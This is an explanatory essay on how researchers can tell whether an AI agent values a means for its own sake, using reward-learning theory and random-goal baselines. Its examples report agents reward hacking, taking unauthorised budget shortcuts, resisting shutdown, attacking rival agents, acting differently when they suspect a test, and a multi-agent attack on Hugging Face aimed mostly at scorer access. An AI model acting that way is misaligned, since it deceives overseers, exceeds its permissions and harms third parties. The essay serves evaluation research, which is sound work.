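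*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward functions that share the same optimal policies in a given environment. One can construct such a function by assigning any value to each state, then choosing the rewards so that every optimal action yields exactly that state's value and every other action yields less. The set includes all the shaped versions and many others.

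An agent's mistakes help narrow the set of possible rewards, because an agent with noisy choices errs less often when more is at stake. In the noisy-choice model with β = 10, a junction bonus of 0.5 raises the probability that an agent with the rewards above goes right from 87% to 99.9%, assuming it then chooses B2. A researcher could detect this difference with enough runs, but not in an optimal agent, which would go right every time with or without the bonus. But Skalse and colleagues show that shaping cannot be detected even from noisy behaviour. The researcher also needs the right model of the noise, since a more careful agent without the bonus could go right just as often.

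Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the ambiguity to how an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to. They study agents that maximise reward but also get credit for varying their choices. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk numbers, but an observer can learn only n(k − 1) from the policy, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state, so the observer can choose any value for the junction and still find a reward function that fits the policy.

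### What a change of environment can settle

We can separate the two parts of an action's value by observing the agent in a second environment where the junction leads to something different. Cao and colleagues prove that, for their agents, observing the policy in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward function up to an added constant. Observing it under two different discount factors can also be enough.

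The researcher can't usually reset the target's discount factor, but she can make the future less certain. Suppose she ends nine runs in ten as soon as the agent reaches the junction, and the agent knows this. Without the bonus, going right is worth only a tenth of the best B reward on average, so 7.5% of the ensemble goes right. Agents with the bonus collect it on arrival, and 57.5% of them go right. The likelihood ratio is 7.7, compared with 1.31 on the ordinary fork.

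Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x, which runs through another square, y. The agent may want only x, or it may also want y, though less. Moving the walls shows which is true. A second maze reveals that y has a reward of its own. In a third, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how its rewards for the two compare.

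This kind of doubt is called experimental because more experiments can remove it. The remaining doubt is called representational. No experiment can reveal the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

This is compatible with the result that no change of environment can expose a shaping reward, because Amin and Singh attach rewards to individual states. A shaping reward depends on both the state the agent leaves and the one it enters, so their reward functions can represent it only as a constant. Restricting rewards to states therefore removes the ambiguity by assumption.

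If the experimenter can arrange any transitions, Amin and Singh's method needs few environments. It first finds the states the agent likes best and least by having it choose between pairs. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble over those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Seven such choices locate a state's reward to within 1% of the range. Applied to the junction, the method would measure its reward relative to things the agent cares about, which solves the problem of scale.

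In practice, researchers have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where they could only move the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. To choose each further maze, their algorithm picks the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that earlier identifiability results, including those of Cao and colleagues, treat the observer as passive and don't consider which environments to choose.

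Fitting a reward function to an agent's behavior in one environment and relying on it in another is riskier than observing the agent in both. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on which state follows an action, and the new environment changes enough of the states that actions lead to, data from the first environment can place almost no constraint on the rewards that matter in the second.

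A new environment is useful only if the competing goals lead to different behaviour there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy, an unintended goal that training might produce, is also optimal for the intended goal. The ordinary fork is non-distinguishing when B2 is the favourite under both goals and only one of them includes a junction bonus. Adding a direct door to B2 and a small penalty for using the junction makes it distinguishing.

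They prove that when environments that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough in training, an agent can score close to the maximum and still pursue the proxy. In that case, good performance in training is no evidence that the agent treats a means only as a means. They propose training on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In their grid worlds, such methods were more robust than ordinary training, although agents sometimes still pursued the proxy.

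### Reward functions that mix means with ends

One way for an agent to acquire a taste for a means is to learn it from people. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine what happens when the reward function given to an AI system mixes what people want with what helps them get it. They write r for the person's true reward and V* for the value of each state, which includes the rewards a person can expect from there. Apart from scale and an added constant, the mixed reward function is

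$$\hat r=(1-\kappa)\,r+\kappa V_*$$

where κ, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

The main example has three states. The common state gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the instrumental state. The instrumental state gives the person a reward of −1. The agent can stay there indefinitely or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the start.

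Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that keeps moving gets the person an average reward of 0.19 per step. The instrumental state has a high value because a reward of 20 is one step away, so the mixed reward function makes the state attractive in itself. Once κ exceeds about 6%, an agent that maximises the mixed reward stays there permanently, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation above zero, this happens if M is large enough and ε small enough.

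They expect conflation to do the most harm in environments where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay indefinitely in some states with high value but low reward. For example, in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder to get a key, which would complete the level and end the game. Its learned reward function rewarded getting close to the key, so the agent stayed on the top rung.

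Learning rewards from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, a common method, can cause conflation. The method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip, but they may also consider where the clip leaves the agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (AAAI 2026) proves that if people judge single moves in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, unlimited data produce a reward function equal to V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. Longer clips produce a mixture.

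Using V* as the potential in a shaping reward would have been harmless, because the agent would lose the credit whenever it returned to a less valuable state. Marklund and colleagues mention a simulated cyclist from 1998 that earned rewards for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it indefinitely. Ng and colleagues show that some well-known failures of shaping come from rewards that are not differences in potential.

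Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they consider their definition too strict for most real reward functions. The example still suggests a test. If agents can stay at the junction, and those that like it earn 0.5 for each step there, about 6% of those agents will settle there because they value all four end states at less than 0.5. In an ensemble with zero reward at the junction, no agent will settle there. Few agents that like the junction would show it this way, but if one did, it would be hard to explain its staying as a way to use the exits.

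### Habits without a plan

An agent may also keep collecting a means that it neither wants nor plans to use. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model moved through small grids towards a goal square. In one version it had to pick up a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another version it could choose between two equally short paths, one containing a useless key, and it collected the key in 67% of runs.

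An agent that values only the goal square has no reason to take a detour for a useless key or to prefer the path that contains one. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and that the instructions didn't always override this association, but they don't conclude that the model wants keys.

The part of an agent that chooses actions can also differ from the part that estimates their value. Many reinforcement learning agents have an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun the actor had learned one proxy, moving right, while the critic had learned another, valuing a location. An observer who infers a goal from the agent's moves learns about the actor, and no other part of the agent may represent that goal.

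A habit can look like a very strong preference in a price test. An agent that always turns right does so whether the price is 0.5 or zero, so its first move gives the same ratio of 3.76 as that of an agent that wants B2 badly. Testing several prices can help. An agent with a bonus of 0.5 and end-state rewards between 0 and 1 never pays more than 1.5, and such agents go right less often as the price approaches that limit. If the target goes right equally often at every price, including prices above 1.5, habit becomes the better explanation, provided the agent has had a chance to learn what each price is.

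### What a match or a mismatch supports

If most agents in a random-goal ensemble acquire spare computing time, and the target agent does too, this is direct evidence that most goals in the distribution favour acquiring it in that environment. It doesn't show that the target acquired it as a means to another goal, or that doing so was harmless.

To find out why the target acquired computing time, the researcher needs evidence about the target itself, such as whether it stops acquiring more when the extra time has no use.

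| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The target matches the baseline when the behaviour is free | Most goals would lead to it | Whether the target also wants the thing for itself |
| It matches the baseline over many choices at a high price | It has no strong liking for the thing | Whether it has a weak one |
| It exceeds the baseline at a high price | The thing matters more to it than to most random-goal agents | Whether it likes the thing, has an unusual use for it, or acts from habit |
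| It continues when the thing has no use | Ordinary usefulness is not the reason | Whether it acts from preference, habit or a mistake about the use |

A difference from the baseline can also come from an unsuitable goal distribution or from a difference in skill.

This distinction doesn't show whether the behaviour is harmless. Marklund and colleagues describe two ways an AI system could come to avoid being switched off. It might have another goal that it can't achieve once it is off, which is the familiar argument from convergence. Or its designers might want it to shut down, but give it a mixed reward function that credits each step towards doing so. It could then keep collecting that credit by staying on, and would in effect value staying on for its own sake. Only the first system behaves as most agents with random goals would, but both resist being switched off.

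The reason an agent gathers computing time still matters for choosing a remedy. If it does so as a means to finish its task, giving it an easier way to finish may be enough to stop it. But an agent that wants computing time for its own sake will keep gathering it even after the task is done.

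## Applying the comparison to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or an email account, and chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last one. People give it a goal in words, for example "sort this mailbox by urgency". A goal in this form doesn't come with a reward function, so a researcher can't compute the best policy for it. She also has to write a pool of goals to draw from, because there is no natural uniform distribution over English sentences.

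Training also influences the agent, because it leaves the model with habits, and perhaps preferences, that carry over to every instruction. Solving a maze for a random reward function produces an agent with only that goal, whereas giving a language model a random written goal produces the same model following a different instruction. The baseline rate is then the share of instructions under which this model shows the behaviour, which can differ a lot from the share of goals that favour the behaviour.

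### A workable design

The researcher writes a few hundred goals before she tests anything. They might cover programming, office work, research and games, with a few odd ones such as giving every file a name that rhymes. It helps if whoever writes the goals doesn't know which behaviour is under study, because knowing might lead them to favour goals that call for it. The researcher then draws goals by a rule she stated in advance, such as numbering them and taking 100 with a random number generator. If two thirds of the pool concerns programming, about two thirds of the ensemble will too, so she has to justify the mix just as she would justify a distribution over rewards.

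Every run gets the same tools, budget, files and surrounding instructions, and only the sentence stating the goal changes. Small differences in the rest of the prompt can greatly affect what an agent does. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how twelve features of a situation affect how often models do things people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from a chief executive. Instructions to act independently, and warnings against acting in ways people wouldn't approve of, had some of the largest effects. Ending a goal with "whatever it takes" would therefore change the instructions about how to act as well as the goal.

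A program should check what changed in the environment to decide whether a run counts. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this for agents at simulated office jobs, checking, for example, whether credits had left another team's budget. Using a language model as the judge is riskier. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) had two judge models decide whether a model's answers to 76 tasks showed convergent instrumental reasoning, such as plans to evade shutdown. The judges assessed answers from 16 stages of the model's training. They agreed on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the stage where the measured rate of such reasoning was highest, which is hardly more than chance.

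The experiment includes two conditions besides the ensemble of agents with random goals. In one, the agent receives the goal of interest, such as "accumulate as much computing time as you can", which shows how often the model produces the behavior under study when told to pursue that goal. In the other, the agent receives the same tools and environment but no goal.

The behaviour may be so rare at first that the researcher has to adjust the environment to see it. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no cases in early versions of their environments. They warn against adjusting an environment while watching only one condition. If a researcher keeps changing a scenario in which the model faces replacement until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall, partly because she selected a version that happened to produce it with the threat present. Järviniemi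 and colleagues instead tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. With a random-goal ensemble, the researcher can test adjustments on some goals from the pool and draw new goals for the final comparison.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's agent, whose job is to sort mailboxes, reserves ten hours of spare computing time on a shared cluster. A researcher builds a sealed copy of the cluster, draws 100 random goals, and runs the agent four times on each. The behaviour being compared is reserving ten hours or more.

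| Condition | Runs | Runs that reserve the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random goals, four runs each | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Told to accumulate computing time | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| No goal | 100 | 54 | 54% |

The likelihood ratio for wanting computing time is 0.96/0.60 = 1.6, or 0.68 bits. If the researcher stopped there, she would conclude that the agent did what would serve most goals on this cluster.

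Her baseline rate is less precise than it would be with 400 independent runs, because runs with the same goal tend to turn out alike. If the four runs for each goal always agreed, she would have only 100 independent observations, and the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way instead of five. Running more goals once each is usually better than running a few goals many times.

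The last row of the table casts doubt on her conclusion. An agent with no goal has no obvious use for the time, but it still reserved the time in 54 of 100 runs. The six-point gap between this condition and the ensemble could easily be due to chance.

### A disposition that every member shares

The main flaw in this design is that every member of the ensemble is the same model. If training has taught the model to take spare computing time, it will do so under most instructions, and the baseline rate will be high. The researcher would see much the same result if computing time were useful for most goals. If the model also takes computing time in the no-goal condition, that suggests training is the cause but doesn't prove it, since a model without instructions may expect a task and prepare for it.

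It helps to check whether each goal would benefit from the extra time. Suppose only 12 of the 100 would, such as rendering a film.

| Goals | Runs | Runs that reserve the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 goals that need the extra time | 48 | 45 | 94% |
| 88 goals that don't | 352 | 195 | 55% |

The agent reserves computing time more often when it is useful, but on the other 88 goals it does so about as often as with no goal. Agents that reserved time only when it helped would have a baseline rate of 12%. If an agent that wants computing time always takes it, the likelihood ratio relative to that rate is 8.3, or 3.1 bits. With this baseline, the same act by the mailbox agent is fairly good evidence of something beyond usefulness, although a trained habit would explain it as well as a desire would.

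Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models in the same 56 situations, three times each, and counted how often they took a shortcut that was usually against the rules. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. If a researcher built an ensemble from only one of these models, her baseline rate would depend heavily on which one she chose.

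A single model can also change this much during training. Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released model, at several stages of its training. It showed convergent instrumental reasoning on 25.0% of the tasks after learning from example answers. The rate rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% by the end. The tasks stayed the same, so the change must come from the model or from how the judge scored its answers. Each rate is based on only 76 answers, but the 95% intervals for the highest rate (34% to 58%) and the final rate (5% to 20%) don't overlap.

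Researchers can partly address this by repeating the ensemble with models from other developers. If the models all reserve computing time at similar rates, a quirk of one company's training becomes a less likely explanation. But developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models may share a disposition. The models also differ in skill, which alone can shift the baseline rate.

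A scripted planner is an ordinary program that searches the available actions for the best way to reach each goal, so it has no trained dispositions. It produced the figure of 12 goals in the example. Someone has to translate every goal into a condition the program can check, so vague goals such as "be useful to the team" have to be left out. The planner also has exact figures for how long each job will take, whereas a language model doesn't and may sensibly reserve extra time in case it needs it. The planner's rate can therefore be too low as a baseline for an agent that faces uncertainty.

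Another option is a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not trained further as an assistant. It lacks any disposition that the later training created. But it often fails to follow a goal or use a tool correctly, so its behaviour may be closer to the random-action baseline. Its training text also includes plenty of fiction in which machines seize resources. The earliest-stage model that Alparslan and colleagues tested had already been trained on example answers, so their results don't show what a base model would do.

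The researcher can also measure the model's habits in an environment where she knows the planner's baseline. For example, she can describe the fork in words and tell the agent which of the four end states to reach, choosing each equally often. Of 100 competent agents, about 75 should go right. If 90 do, about 15 of the 25 that should have gone left went right instead, out of habit or confusion. Similarly, in the grid worlds of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the agent reached its goal less often with the useless key present than in identical grids without it. But a habit the agent shows in a small puzzle may not appear when it works on a company's network.

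### Role-play, suspicion and refusals

An unusual goal can lead a model to play a role. If the pool includes "cover the moon in paperclips", the model may imitate the ruthless machines described in its training data, and the baseline rate will include that role-playing. Framing can have a large effect. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt, but in only 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. These percentages could come from as few as six trials per prompt, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials under both prompts.

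To limit role-play, the researcher can state every goal in the same plain tone and report the odd goals separately. Leaving out the odd goals would make the ensemble less varied.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the transcripts of all 1,680 runs and found 11 in which the model clearly wrote that it might be in a test. It didn't take the shortcut in ten of them. The search can't detect suspicions that the model didn't write down. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, recent Claude models showed the most awareness of being tested. When a model's goal conflicted with what people wanted, the odds of such remarks at most doubled, a smaller increase than the researchers had expected. If strange goals make models more suspicious than ordinary ones do, they will lower the baseline rate for a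 reason unrelated to the goals' usefulness. The researcher should therefore compare how often models mention a test in each condition.

Refusals bias the sample because a model is most likely to refuse goals that sound harmful, and some of these may be the goals that most favour gathering resources. Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 100 goals and shows the behaviour for 44 of the other 80. Dropping the refusals gives a baseline rate of 55%. If the agent had accepted every goal, the rate could have been anywhere from 44% to 64%. Replacing each refused goal with a new random one would leave the bias in place and make it harder to notice, so the researcher should report how many goals the model refused and what they were.

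### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have drawn final goals at random for language-model agents and counted how many of them behave alike. *Instrumental Choices* comes closest, with seven tasks that each have an official route and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to cover a shortfall in a cloud-services budget. It can cut usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. The researchers varied the conditions around each task, including whether the official route worked, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, and whether the shortcut was useful.

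The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and 73 of those runs came from three of the seven tasks. Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 runs in 210 to 37. GLM-5.1, for instance, moved 500 credits out of another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and about 0.5% if it was useless. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference.

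This is good evidence that usefulness affects the behaviour. But each task has one goal and its own environment, so the study can't show how often other goals would lead to the same shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that usefulness for a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. A researcher could build a random-goal ensemble from their work by keeping the budget office unchanged and giving the agents a hundred different jobs there.

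*Propensity Inference* is much larger, with 628,653 runs across 23 models and 11 environments. Järviniemi and colleagues set the values of twelve features randomly and independently, so they could estimate the effect of each one. One feature was whether the prompt gave the model a goal. Where stating a goal or adding a conflict with people's goals had a clear effect, it increased the disapproved behaviour in 92% of cases. Whether the action would achieve anything had only a small effect. The researchers take this as some evidence that concern for consequences doesn't strongly drive the behaviour, though they add that the models may have missed the cue, which was often subtle. The goal in this study is only present or absent. Drawing it from a pool instead would make the experiment very close to a random-goal ensemble.

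Studies of self-preservation are further from this comparison, because the scenario usually supplies the motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two such studies, one of which tested 16 models in crises where harmful action was the only way for the model to protect its goal. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means from simpler patterns of behaviour that the scenario triggers. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), the prompt gives each agent the primary goal of surviving by maintaining its personal power. Because the instructions make survival the final goal, these runs could serve as the goal-of-interest condition but not as the baseline.

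An older benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, used random actions as its reference point. Pan and colleagues built it in 2023 from 134 text adventure games, with labels for actions that harm others or bring power. Power here combines physical energy, money, social standing and influence on others' well-being, and an agent that acts at random scores 100. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues reran the comparison on ten of the games.

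| Agent | Power | Game points |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 100 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning agent, trained on each game | 163.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted with the game's achievements | 101.0 | 12.8 |

Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, gained almost exactly as much power as an agent acting at random. It also earned hardly any more points, so weak play explains the result at least as well as a lack of interest in power. The trained agent gained far more power, but any agent that plays these games well might do the same. A researcher could test this by training agents on achievements drawn at random from each game and measuring their power.

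Xu and Rivera did work with random rewards, but their 2024 experiment on a language model compared two kinds of training signal, as a counterpart to their comparison of sparse and dense rewards. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal that covered either every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text or only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier then learned to use the copies' internal activity to tell them apart. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and ranked the ten-token copies between the one-token and all-token ones. But every copy was learning to predict the same kind of text, so the experiment did not vary the models' goals and provides no baseline rate for any behaviour.

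### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents in one of OpenAI's tests of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' goals, among other things, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each gave in its written reasoning.

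| Reason for joining the attack | Participants out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

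About 60% of these agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail. Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

These figures describe the agents' stated reasons but don't show how many agents with other goals would have joined the attack. A researcher could estimate that number with a random-goal baseline by rebuilding the situation in a sealed system with simulated outside companies and giving agents goals drawn randomly from a pool. Some goals would be achievable, some impossible, and some would involve no scorer. If few agents joined except those with an impossible task and a scorer to satisfy, the result would support METR's account. If most joined regardless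 of their goal, interest in the scorer would explain much less, and a shared disposition would become a serious alternative.

One candidate is a tendency to go along with other agents. The participants communicated through a message board, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active there joined in. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents that influence each other are not independent observations, so 700 participants provide much less evidence than 700 separate runs. A baseline would need many separate groups of agents, and the researcher would have to count each group as one observation.

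Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for others. An agent that wanted only its own passing score would normally have no reason to do this, so volunteering is better evidence of what an agent wants than joining the attack is. But some of the volunteers believed they had almost no chance of passing anyway, so they thought they were risking little. A researcher could vary how much volunteers risk by also asking agents that still expect to pass.

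The rebuilt test would still have the problem of a shared disposition. METR couldn't query the main model involved, an internal OpenAI system, and its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. Even with access to that model, a researcher would have to run the same groups with another developer's models to learn whether the attack came from the situation or from how OpenAI trained its agents.
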